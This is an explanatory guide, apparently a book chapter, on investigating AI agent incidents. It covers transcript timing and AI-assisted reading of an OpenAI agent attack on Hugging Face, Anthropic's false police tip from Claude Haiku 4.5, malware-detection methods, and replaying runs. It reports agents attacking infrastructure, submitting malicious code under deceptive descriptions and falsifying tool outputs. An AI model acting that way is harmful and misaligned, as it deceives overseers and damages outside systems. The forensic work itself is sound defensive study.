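The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the steps in between. OpenAI said it couldn't recover all of those in the time available, so the investigators estimated them.

They looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They then spread the steps evenly between two such moments. If step *a* happened at time *t*ₐ and step *b* at time *t*_b, the estimate for a step *k* between them is

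*t*ₖ = *t*ₐ + (*k* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*) × (*t*_b − *t*ₐ)

Suppose step 40 happened at 14:00 and step 60 at 14:10. Step 45 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:02:30. This estimate assumes that every step takes equally long. If step 41 was a program that ran for nine minutes, step 45 happened after 14:09.

The investigators tested the method by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbors and comparing the two. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so most of the tests were easy. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

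OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 steps from its own systems. In ten of these steps, an agent had learned the time, and the investigators' times were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between steps of that kind, and the investigators' estimates were right to within a few minutes. Twenty is a small sample, but this is the better check because the exact times came from a separate source.

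Times this accurate can show the attack growing over an afternoon, but not which of two agents had an idea first if the agents acted a minute apart.

### Using AI to read the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, so people couldn't read them all in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, which used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free.

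The investigators ran twelve searches over the whole collection, each for one kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to deceive people. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, then wrote a report. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the reports came to well over a thousand pages, and they didn't have time to read all of them properly.

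The AI readers made several kinds of mistake:

- One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.
- The first search for deception missed the false entries that some transcripts contained. The investigators found them later and added a search aimed at tampering, which also overlooked at least one case they knew about.
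- One reader played down a plainly deceptive act. An agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the reader's summary didn't make the deception clear.

The last mistake points to the model's tendency to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Greenblatt reports no sign that it lied in its analysis but isn't confident that the investigators would have noticed a lie. A model from another company would have been safer for at least some of the reading.

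The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say that they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI. Both claims are probably true, and together they suggest using AI to find passages and having people judge them.

The invoice company can work out when it needs a model's help to read the transcripts. The distinct text of one run is about 120,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words. One person reading 250 words a minute can finish it in six hours, and someone should do this for night 41. Reading all 41 nights would take about 246 hours, or six working weeks. If the company uses a model for the other 40, it should mix in a few transcripts altered to contain known faults and check how many of the faults the model finds. A person should also read some of the transcripts that the model marks as clean.

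The Hugging Face investigation was limited in scope as well as time. OpenAI restricted it to events from June 26 to July 13, which left out the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The scope also excluded how training had produced the behavior, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had handled its own inquiry. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They admit that they made some decisions about wording and redaction partly to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in those weeks, but not a full account of why the incident happened.

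### Searching old runs for harm that nobody noticed

An investigation usually starts when somebody notices damage. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for damage. It found three incidents involving six of 141,006 test runs, according to first results quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

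Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Even an automated search that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless runs would give reviewers about 1,410 false alarms along with the six real cases. A later review covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and wrongly flagging 1% of those would produce about 4.8 million false alarms.

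A search's results also depend on what its designers thought to look for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, describes automated monitors that searched recent tests for models escaping their sandboxes and for sandboxes with faulty settings. The monitors found various faulty settings that models had used, but no escapes from the company's sandbox software and no harm to outside systems.

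Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic reported the incident on October 9. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it remembered seeing somebody who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

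A search for escapes would probably have missed this run, because the model's task had sent it to the website it was using. The police had a dated copy of the tip all along, but their system had marked it as spam, so no detective followed it up. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic took two months to report the tip, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

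Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. It could extend its review back to July only because it still had the transcripts.

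## Finding related runs when no two scripts match, with methods from polymorphic malware

Once the company has found the script that deleted 4,312 invoices, it has to check whether any other run did the same thing. The agent ran on forty earlier nights, and people might not have noticed a few missing invoices. With a conventional program, the investigator would hash the harmful file and search the company's records for other copies. That search would find nothing in this case, because the model wrote a new script every night and all 41 have different hashes.

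A hash can show that two scripts are identical, but not that they are nearly identical or that they do the same thing.

Malware analysts, who study malicious programs, have dealt with this problem since the late 1980s. Much of what they learned applies to agents too.

### Polymorphic and metamorphic code

Early antivirus programs searched files for signatures, short sequences of bytes that occurred in a known virus and hardly anywhere else. Virus writers responded with encryption. Cascade, which appeared in 1987, scrambled most of its code with a key that varied from file to file. A scrambled program can't run, so Cascade began with a short readable routine, the decryptor, that restored the rest. The decryptor was the same in every copy, so antivirus programs could search for that instead.

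In polymorphic code, the underlying program, called the body, stays the same, but each copy encrypts it with a new key and puts a differently written decryptor in front of it. Mark Washburn, an American researcher, wrote the first known polymorphic virus, 1260, around 1990. It varied its decryptor by shuffling instructions and adding useless ones. A Bulgarian virus writer called Dark Avenger soon released a "mutation engine" that let other people make their own viruses polymorphic.

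A toy cipher shows why this defeats a search for fixed text. Shifting every letter of DELETE forward by one place gives EFMFUF, and shifting by three gives GHOHWH. The results have no letters in common, but both decrypt to DELETE.

Metamorphic code rewrites its own instructions in each generation so that they look different but do the same work, which leaves no fixed body to decrypt. Regswap, an early Windows example from 1998, kept its instructions and changed only which registers (the processor's small storage slots) they used. Apparition, from about the same time, carried its own source code. If it found a compiler on the victim's computer, it added or removed junk code and compiled a new version of itself.

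The invoice scripts are closer to metamorphic code, because no common program is hidden inside them. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, use "polymorphism" for all variation in code that models write, but accept that some of it is more like metamorphism.

### Emulation, memory capture and normalization

Antivirus programs detected polymorphic viruses mainly by emulation. The antivirus program loads a suspicious file into an emulator, which is software that imitates a computer, and executes the file's instructions one by one until the file starts running code that it has just written to memory. By then the decryptor has usually finished, so the antivirus program can search the decrypted virus body for an ordinary signature.

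Emulation works without the key and keeps the virus off the real machine. But a scanner can spend only a moment on each file, so a decryptor can run long loops until the scanner gives up. Some malware also checks for signs of an emulator and does nothing if it finds any. Emulation also doesn't reveal a common body in metamorphic code.

Analysts can instead run the program on an isolated machine and copy the memory once the code is readable. A physical machine gives the malware less to detect than a virtual one. Timing the copy is difficult because the code may still be encrypted or may already be gone. Some programs decrypt only the piece they are about to run.

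Memory may be the only place to find code that never reaches the disk. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described HONESTCUE, a program that installs other malware. It requests source code from Google's Gemini model, then compiles and runs it in memory, leaving no file of the generated code to recover. For PowerShell, script block logging can record the code when it runs, so the analyst doesn't have to capture memory at the right moment.

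Normalization is used when analysts can read the code but it varies from copy to copy. Software converts every version to a standard form by removing comments, renaming variables in order of appearance and deleting instructions that have no effect. For example, `for inv in rows:` and `for r in results:` both become `for v1 in v2:`. The converted versions may then be similar enough to have the same ordinary hash.

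A normalizer undoes only the kinds of change its author thought of, and no program can recognize every pair of equivalent programs. Deliberate filler makes normalization harder. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes LONGSTREAM, malware used against Ukrainian organizations, which checks Windows' daylight saving time settings in 32 places. A conservative normalizer might keep those lines, because a call to the operating system could affect what the program does.

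### Similarity hashing

A similarity hash gives related files related fingerprints, so that an investigator can search for near matches. One well-known program, ssdeep, works in four steps:

1. It slides a small window over the file and computes a checksum at each position.
2. Wherever the checksum hits a preset value, it ends one piece of the file and starts the next.
3. It reduces each piece to one character, which gives a short string for the whole file.
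4. It compares two files by counting the edits needed to turn one string into the other, and converts the count to a score from 0 to 100.

The cuts depend only on nearby text, so an extra line at the top of a file changes only one or two characters of the hash. The method is fast, works on any type of file and doesn't require running the file. It fails when differences are spread throughout the text, because nearly every piece changes. Scripts that a model writes from scratch differ in this way, and a forty-line script has few pieces to begin with.

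Similar text also doesn't mean similar harm. Suppose the command that did the damage on night 41 was `DELETE FROM invoices WHERE status = 'pending'`. A simple measure of similarity, the Jaccard index, divides the features that two texts share by all the features that occur in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If the features are pairs of neighboring words and symbols, and the list of IDs counts as one symbol, two other commands compare with night 41's as follows.

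| Command | Shared pairs | Similarity | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DELETE FROM invoices WHERE status = 'void'` | 5 of 7 | 0.71 | Deletes canceled invoices |
| `DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id IN (IDs of all pending invoices)` | 3 of 9 | 0.33 | Deletes the same invoices as on night 41 |

The command that repeats the damage gets less than half the score of the one that doesn't.

Hortea and colleagues tested similarity matching on 200 programs in Lua, a small scripting language. A model wrote all of them for the same task, and all passed functional tests. The model had instructions to vary its code when writing 100 of them, but no such instructions for the rest. Each program had four parts, which the researchers compared separately.

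They first compared structure by parsing each part into a tree, counting the changes needed to turn one tree into another, and dividing by the size of the larger tree. A score of 0 means the structures are identical. Even when nobody had asked for variety, two versions of the same part differed by an average of 0.24 to 0.38 for three of the four parts. A standard clustering program, which groups items that lie close together, left 91% of the versions of one part outside any group. In the deliberately varied set, it left out 88% to 93% for three of the parts, so an investigator who relied on it would have missed most of the related programs.

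The researchers then used code embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a neural network that should place programs with similar functions close together. In the varied set, all 100 versions of a part fell into one group for three of the four parts. Hortea and colleagues count this as a problem for defenders, who can't tell the variants apart, but it looks useful to an investigator who wants to find related runs. However, the comparison included no unrelated programs, so it doesn't show whether the embeddings would have separated those from the variants. If the embeddings don't reflect small differences, they might well group the "void" and "pending" scripts together.

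Plain text search worked best. One short token sequence matched all 100 versions of two of the parts, and no part needed more than three sequences to match every version. The parts had to call one another by fixed file and function names, which the model did not change.

Hortea and colleagues conclude that text signatures and similarity hashes still work against such code. Their data support this for text signatures, but they didn't test similarity hashes. They also warn that a program written in one piece wouldn't have these fixed connections. The invoice scripts are written in one piece, and their only fixed names come from the database, such as `invoices` and `status`, which also appear in harmless scripts.

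### Behavioral signatures

A behavioral signature describes what a program does to its surroundings. To make one, analysts run the program in a sandbox or collect logs from a machine where it ran. They discard routine events, replace incidental details, such as the random name of a temporary file, with a general description, and search other logs for the resulting pattern. A rewritten program still matches if its effects are the same.

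An intrusion on June 3, 2026 shows why analysts want to link attacks whose scripts don't match. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports that the attacker listed a company's users and computers with a PowerShell script, apparently written by AI for that attack. The security firm Huntress recovered and rebuilt the script. No existing text signature could have matched it, because nobody had used it before. The attacker's other methods were familiar. They logged in remotely with stolen credentials, put tools in a common Windows folder and sent the data out through legitimate cloud software.

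*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) also concludes, from 405 samples of malware with some connection to AI, that AI changed how people wrote the code but not how it ran, so existing behavioral detection still caught it. McBroom works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells that kind of detection. Only 12 of the samples turned up on computers protected by the company's main monitoring product, and the company can't count attacks its products missed. The argument is sound, but a perfect blocking record is weaker evidence with so few cases.

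Behavioral signatures commonly fail in two ways. They can miss a program that does nothing harmful while it is being recorded, and they can flag harmless programs that behave like harmful ones. For example, one of Splunk's ransomware rules raises an alarm at 100 or more deletions of certain file types, which an ordinary clean-up job could also trigger.

A signature can also capture effects of the test machine rather than the malware. In *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, the security company Splunk presents repeated restarts and strained resources on its test machine as signs of a sophisticated attack. It also mentions that the machine was probably too weak for the language model it was running, which would explain at least some of these events. Splunk does advise checking for innocent causes.

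### Malware that calls a language model

Like the invoice agent, some recent malware requests code from a language model and runs the reply. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team identified LameHug, which Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls PROMPTSTEAL. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation, and Google attributes it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. Two other examples are PromptLock, which is ransomware from an academic study, and PROMPTFLUX, which was still experimental when Google described it.

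The model's replies can vary on every run, but the program that asks for them has to contain some fixed information.

| Malware | What the model writes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Windows commands that collect system details and documents | The prompts, the model's name, the address of the model service, the folder for stolen files |
| PromptLock | Lua scripts that search, copy and encrypt files | The prompts, the model's name, the server addresses |
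| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware's own code | The prompt, the access key, the model service's address, the log file's name |

Investigators can search for these constants. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe searching a year of files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. They looked for the distinctive formats of model providers' access keys and found over 7,000 samples with more than 6,000 different keys. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* adds that most of these were harmless leaks, so a key is a reason to examine a file but weak evidence that the file is malicious.

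The two researchers also searched for text that looked like a prompt and had a small language model judge whether its purpose was malicious. This led them to MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware that uses a language model.

Cisco's security group Talos has turned this approach into a toolkit. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes up to 24 filters that search existing reports about files, so analysts don't have to download or run the malware. The toolkit distinguishes between files that contain a trace of AI, files whose combination of traces suggests they use it, and files that match a known family. A graph links samples that share features such as a domain or an AI provider.

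Separating these levels is wise because a single trace can mislead. Akamai, another security company, found malware that disguised messages to its control server as calls to a model.

Constants can also change or be hard to recognize. One version of LameHug stores its prompt encoded, so a plain text search would miss it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the operators of the Android malware PROMPTSPY can replace its access keys and servers while it is running. HONESTCUE's prompts look like ordinary programming questions, so a search for malicious wording would probably miss them.

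### Recovering commands from the model's replies

An investigator who has the model's reply doesn't need to find the code on the disk, because the reply contains it. In Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload*, analysts intercepted the model's answers to LameHug and used them to reconstruct the commands, which ran standard Windows tools to describe the computer and copied documents from several folders into one place. This establishes what ran on the machine whose traffic the analysts captured, but not on other machines, because the model may have answered the same prompt differently for another victim.

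PromptLock took more work. The analysts redirected the malware to their own model server, which let them read some of the prompts. The server was slow and some requests timed out, so they extracted all the prompts from the program and submitted them by hand. The encryption script they got back worked after small corrections.

That script is useful for testing an alarm because PromptLock would run something like it. But Splunk got the script by prompting the model again, so it isn't evidence of what PromptLock ran on any particular computer.

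PROMPTFLUX leaves better evidence because it logs the model's replies to a file in the computer's temporary folder, where an investigator may find the original text. But it requests the "latest" version of a Gemini model, and that name alone doesn't identify which version wrote the replies.

For the invoice agent, the constants are less helpful than they are for malware. Every run has the same instruction, harness and database account, so these can't separate the bad nights from the rest of the 41. The constants are more useful if the company has several agents. An investigator can search all the agents' recorded inputs for the supplier's misleading email, and might find that an agent that schedules payments also read it. Its script would have nothing in common with the invoice script, but the run could still be part of the same incident.

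### Three behavioral signatures in 41 nights

To find earlier runs with the same effect, the investigator needs a signature suited to a database. It can consist of the table that the script changed, the operation it carried out and the filter that selected the rows. The investigator builds one for each night:

1. Take every command that changed data under the agent's account from the database's log.
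2. Put the commands into a standard form, ignoring capital letters, spacing and the order of conditions.
3. If a command lists individual invoice IDs, look up the old values of those rows and work out what they had in common.
4. Group the nights whose table, operation and filter agree.

The 41 scripts turn out to have three signatures.

| Table | Operation | Filter | Nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Delete | Same supplier and number as an older invoice | 31 |
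| Invoices | Mark as "void" | Same supplier and number as an older invoice | 8 |
| Invoices | Delete | Status is "pending" | 2 (nights 17 and 41) |

Nobody had complained about night 17. The company had paid nearly all its suppliers that afternoon, leaving only nine invoices pending, which the accountants had held back as suspected duplicates. The script deleted all nine, and they were duplicates, but the rule it used would have been disastrous on almost any other night.

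A search for damage would have missed the run on night 17, and so would an alarm set at 100 deletions. The run matters because the rule appeared in it, and the supplier's email didn't arrive until the afternoon before night 41. Something other than the email was therefore enough to produce the rule at least once, though the email could still have made it more likely on night 41.

The match was possible only because the script on night 17 sent the database a command with the filter written in it. If it had sent a list of nine IDs instead, the investigator would have had to infer the filter from the old rows. Those nine rows were both pending and duplicates, so a filter for either would have fitted, and the investigator would probably have grouped night 17 with the 31 harmless nights. The investigator could have corrected that mistake only by reading the saved script, so it is worth keeping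 the code even when the database log is complete.

The signature's level of detail also matters, and the right level depends on the purpose. If the signature left out the filter, night 41 would be grouped with 32 other nights. If it included the exact invoices, every night would have its own signature, and the search would be no better than one by hash. Here the signature must include the filter, because a wrong filter caused the harm.

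### Where the comparison with malware fails

The company is in a much better position than most malware analysts. It runs the agent, so it can save every script as plain text before execution and doesn't have to emulate a decryptor or catch code in memory. There is also usually no adversary trying to hide the code. A comment like "treat pending invoices as duplicates" is therefore probably a sincere description of the next few lines, and searching the old scripts for similar comments is worth a few minutes. The company can't always trust what it finds, though, because an outsider can plant instructions in a document the agent reads, and some of the OpenAI agents discussed earlier falsified their tool outputs.

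In another respect, the company's problem is harder. LameHug's fixed prompts request much the same theft each time, but the invoice agent's instruction never defined "duplicate", so the model can vary what the script does as well as how it is written. On another night it might move pending invoices to an archive table that the company empties every weekend. The invoices would still be lost, but a search for deletions from the invoice table would miss the run.

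Malware may be moving in the same direction. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that can carry out parts of an attack without a human operator. It uses several language models to choose its actions, according to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026), although nobody has confirmed its use in a real attack. If such programs become common, McBroom's finding that AI changes only how people write malware will become less true.

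The company should therefore also test outcomes. For every invoice that a run deleted, moved or changed, the investigator checks whether another valid invoice with the same supplier, number and amount still exists. If none does, the run probably removed an invoice it should have kept, whatever its signature. This test would catch the archive script. It would not flag night 17, because those nine invoices were duplicates, so the investigator can only find that the agent had already used the bad rule by searching for the signature.

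## Running the incident again by replay and by regeneration

The investigator has the script from night 41 and knows that the agent used the same filter on night 17. The records don't show whether the script alone accounts for the missing invoices, or how often the model writes this filter. To find out, the investigator has to run parts of the incident again, by replay or by regeneration.

In a replay, the investigator re-executes the run with the recorded model outputs and tool results, without calling the model again, to test what the recorded code does. To test what the model tends to write, the investigator uses regeneration, which gives the model the recorded input and has it write a new output.

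If a replay deletes the same 4,312 invoices a hundred times in a row, the investigator knows that the script does this reliably, but not how often the model would write such a script. If the model writes a harmless script on regeneration, that is no reason to doubt what the script from night 41 did.

Hydari and Iqbal sort the variation in agents' behavior into layers by where it enters a run. These layers show what replay and regeneration must each keep constant.

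| Where a run can vary | In a replay | In a regeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Plays no part, because the model doesn't run | Left free, so that the investigator can measure it |
| Arithmetic on the model's servers | Plays no part | Usually outside the customer's control |
| Text the model receives | Used to check that each request matches the original | Copied from the record |
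| Parsing, retries and timeouts | Same version of the harness | Same version of the harness |
| Databases, websites and the clock | Recorded answers or a restored copy | Recorded answers or a restored copy |

### Recording at the boundaries

A replay works only if the harness recorded all the unpredictable data that entered the run. For an agent, this data is the model's replies, the tools' results, clock readings, random numbers and network responses. The rest of the run is ordinary code, which does the same thing again when it gets the same data.

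A replay has to set the clock back to the time of the original run, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a script deletes invoices that are at least 30 days old. If the investigator replays it two weeks later with the current date, it will delete invoices that it originally kept because they were only 20 days old.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) addresses this problem with rules for programmers. Its system, ActiveGraph, rebuilds an agent's state from a log of events. Code that reacts to an event may not read the clock, draw a random number or create a random ID directly. It must take the time from the recorded event, get IDs from a generator that repeats the same sequence on replay, and reach the outside world only through functions that record the answers. Programmers can still break these rules, but a strict replay will expose the fault when it produces an event that differs from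 the log.

A model that writes a new script every night can't be relied on to follow such rules, so the invoice company has to enforce them from outside, with a sandbox that supplies a false clock, fixes the seed of Python's random number generator and blocks the network.

### Finding the recorded answer

When the replayed software makes a request, the replay tool has to find the recorded answer to it. ActiveGraph looks up model replies by a hash of the entire request, including the instructions, messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format. It looks up tool results by the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. If the software now sends a slightly different request, the hash changes and the lookup fails, so the investigator knows that the replay has departed from the original run.

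A hash alone can't distinguish two identical requests that got different answers. For example, the invoice agent might use the same query to count the invoices before and after the deletion. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a replay tool that matches calls by tool name and order instead, so the third call to a tool gets that tool's third recorded answer. The replay stops if the software makes more or fewer calls than in the original run, but it doesn't detect a change of order that leaves the number of calls to each tool the same. Matching each request by its hash, and then by how many times that hash has occurred, would solve both problems.

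A replay will eventually make a call with no recorded answer. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) points out that a fixed list of responses isn't enough if the agent makes different calls. The investigator therefore needs a rule for unmatched calls before starting. ActiveGraph's default mode makes a fresh call and logs the reply as a new event. Its strict mode stops at the first event that differs from the log.

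For an investigation, stopping the replay is better than making a fresh call. A fresh call mixes new evidence with old, and it may repeat the damage if it goes to a live tool.

### Replaying the deletion

Generated code complicates replay because the harness treats running a script like any other tool call. If the replay takes every tool result from the record, it will return the recorded exit status of 0 without running the script. The new transcript will match the old one exactly, but the investigator will learn nothing about the code from it.

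Chawla and Koul's cut-point replay avoids this. The investigator chooses which boundaries run live, and Chronicle answers the rest from the record. For night 41, the procedure would be:

1. Restore the database as it stood just before the script ran, on a separate server.
2. Start a sandbox from the recorded container image, with the clock set to 2:09:41 and a password that works only on the copy.
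3. Start the harness, and give it the recorded model replies and the recorded emails.
4. When the harness reaches the call that runs the script, let the script run.
5. Compare the IDs of the rows it deletes with the 4,312 in the original database's log.

If the IDs match, the script is enough to explain the loss. If it deletes only 4,000 of them, something else removed the other 312, or the restored copy differs from the database as it was that night.

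Chawla and Koul designed the method mainly for testing repairs. They built six small agents whose tools lacked a safety check, recorded one failure of each, and wrote a corrected version of every tool. The failures included a refund that used an order number as the amount, a payment to a substituted account, and the deletion of a production file. In another, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. When Chronicle replayed that request, the original tool made the sale again, but the corrected one blocked it.

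The tests failed the faulty tool and passed the corrected one in all six cases. Chawla and Koul compared this with a method that took every answer from the record. That method failed both the faulty and the corrected tools because it ran neither.

Recording with Chronicle added 23 microseconds each time an agent crossed a boundary, or 0.008% of a model call that takes 300 milliseconds. A full replay, which took every answer from the record, gave identical results in 20 repetitions and made no model calls. The recording overhead is negligible, but the replay result is weaker evidence than it sounds because all six agents used a simulated model that always gives the same reply, and none of them had loops or retries. Chronicle also can't yet record tool calls that run in parallel.

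The recordings limit what the tests can catch. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as reversing a comparison, and the tests detected 51. No test built from these recordings could have detected 110 of the other 141, because each recording contains only one input. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through.

The invoice company could use a cut-point test in the same way to confirm that a new limit of 100 deletions per run stops the script from night 41. But the test wouldn't show that 100 is the right limit, and the script from night 17 would stay under it.

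### The replay modes of NovaFabric

The NovaFabric recorder makes users choose a mode, each with its own guarantee. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes five modes in the October 2026 version.

| Mode | What it does | Value for night 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Displays the record without running anything | Reading the steps in order |
| Semantic | Scores recorded replies by how similar their text is | Small, because similar scripts can have different effects |
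| Exact | Checks whether the record contains a fixed software environment and a seed for every call | Would report that there is no seed |
| Mocked | Runs the recorded command again with recorded answers | Replaying the harness |
| Intervention | Runs the command again with an answer changed | Testing possible causes |

The mode names can mislead because "exact" has changed meaning. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's paper of September 2026, "exact" re-executed the run on the same model, and "semantic" sent the recorded requests to a live model, possibly a different one. "Exact" no longer runs anything, so an investigator who reports an "exact replay" should also give the software version.

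The September paper tested the mocked mode on ten recorded scenarios. None of the ten replays called a live model, but only two finished within the 300-second limit. The other eight got stuck trying to reach other machines. NovaFabric replaced the model's replies but let every tool call go out to the real network, because the code for replacing tool results had been written but never connected. The replay's report wrongly listed the tool calls as answered from the record, which made the problem harder to notice.

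A replay of night 41 under that version would have sent the deletion to the real database. The October version supplies recorded results for some Python functions and for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. By default it stops if a call has no recorded result, or if the run ends with a recorded result unused. Seyedkazemi Ardebili hasn't repeated the ten-scenario test with these changes.

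NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them. Whatever tool the company uses, the company should run the replay in an environment with no route to the real database.

Replay also needs the full text of the answers, so the company can't replay an old run if it has kept only the hashes.

### Why the output varies even at temperature zero

Regenerating with the temperature set to zero can still produce different text from the same request. At that setting, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing at random, but the scores themselves can change slightly between runs. Some hosted models don't accept the setting.

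Computers store the scores as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. Suppose a chip keeps three digits, and the score for the token `status` is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04. The true total is 10.16.

- If the chip starts with 10.0, it adds 0.04 and gets 10.04, which it rounds to 10.0. The next three additions disappear in the same way, and the score is 10.0.
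- If the chip adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.16. Adding 10.0 gives 10.16, which it rounds to 10.2.

If the token `number` scores 10.1, the model picks `number` in the first case and `status` in the second. It then generates the rest of the script from a different column name in each case.

Real scores usually shift by much less, so the change matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

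The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling at once. The server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the chip divides the sums among its cores. Each core can take whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum across several cores and combine the parts at the end. The numbers can therefore be added in a different order when a customer sends the same request twice.

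Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that hosted models vary at temperature zero mainly because the batch a request is processed in changes. If a server gets exactly the same batch, it computes exactly the same scores. The paper also argues that a model generating text hardly ever uses operations whose result depends on which core finishes first. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which cores finish, and Yuan and colleagues give a similar account.

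To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the model's addition routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out the same, which strongly supports the lab's explanation.

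The type and number of chips, as well as the batch size, can differ between an incident and its regeneration. Yuan and colleagues ran four smaller models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of these three factors, using BF16, a common number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. For one model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. Models that answered directly varied by less than 2 points on the same test. With FP32, which keeps about seven digits, the variation almost disappeared, though not on every test.

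A change of software can change a model's output more than a change of load. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) switched between two mathematically equivalent programs for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The switch changed 39% to 55% of the texts, depending on the model and the length limit, while under 1% differed between repeated runs with the same program. If the provider updates its servers in the week after night 41, the company may get different scripts from an unchanged model, and may never hear of the update.

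Verma also sent one fixed prompt to a model alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged from the original at token 58. In batches of 32 and 128, it didn't change. When Verma later repeated the series five times, the difference at token 58 never recurred. So batching can change the output, but an investigator can't count on reproducing a particular change by using the same batch size.

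### What deterministic serving costs and who can use it

Deterministic serving means running a model with routines that keep the order of addition fixed. In Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 speed test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts normally. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than normal. The engineers had hardly optimized this demonstration, so the figures are probably a poor estimate of the slowdown today.

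SGLang and vLLM, the two best-known open programs for running models, have since adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on the lab's work. vLLM at first offered its mode only on NVIDIA's H and B series, according to an early edition of its guide, *Batch Invariance*. The current edition adds older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel, and a separate vLLM guide covers two generations of Huawei's Ascend chips.

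A company should test the mode on its own model before relying on it. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried vLLM's first version on several small models, and none gave the same results in different batches. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, an engineer describes an automatic check for identical outputs that sometimes failed on one type of NVIDIA chip with the mode on.

The invoice company uses a hosted model, so it gets deterministic serving only if the provider runs it. To reproduce a script, the mode must have been on when the script was first generated. The script from night 41 was generated in an unknown batch, so a deterministic server switched on afterwards may produce a different script and repeat that one every time. The company also needs the seed and the same software and chips. With all of these, an investigator could also check the recorded tokens against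 the seed to test which model wrote them.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to deterministic output on principle. They argue that a language model computes probabilities, so a single fixed answer hides what else it might have written, and rare but dangerous outputs appear only over many samples. This is a good argument against trusting a single run, but it is less convincing against deterministic serving, because an investigator can still change the seed for each run, collect a wide range of outputs and then repeat any of them exactly.

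Their argument explains why temperature zero is the wrong setting for investigating night 41. If the model usually writes a harmless script, regenerating at temperature zero will tend to produce that script every time. The investigator should use the settings from the night of the incident.

### Reproducibility as a rate

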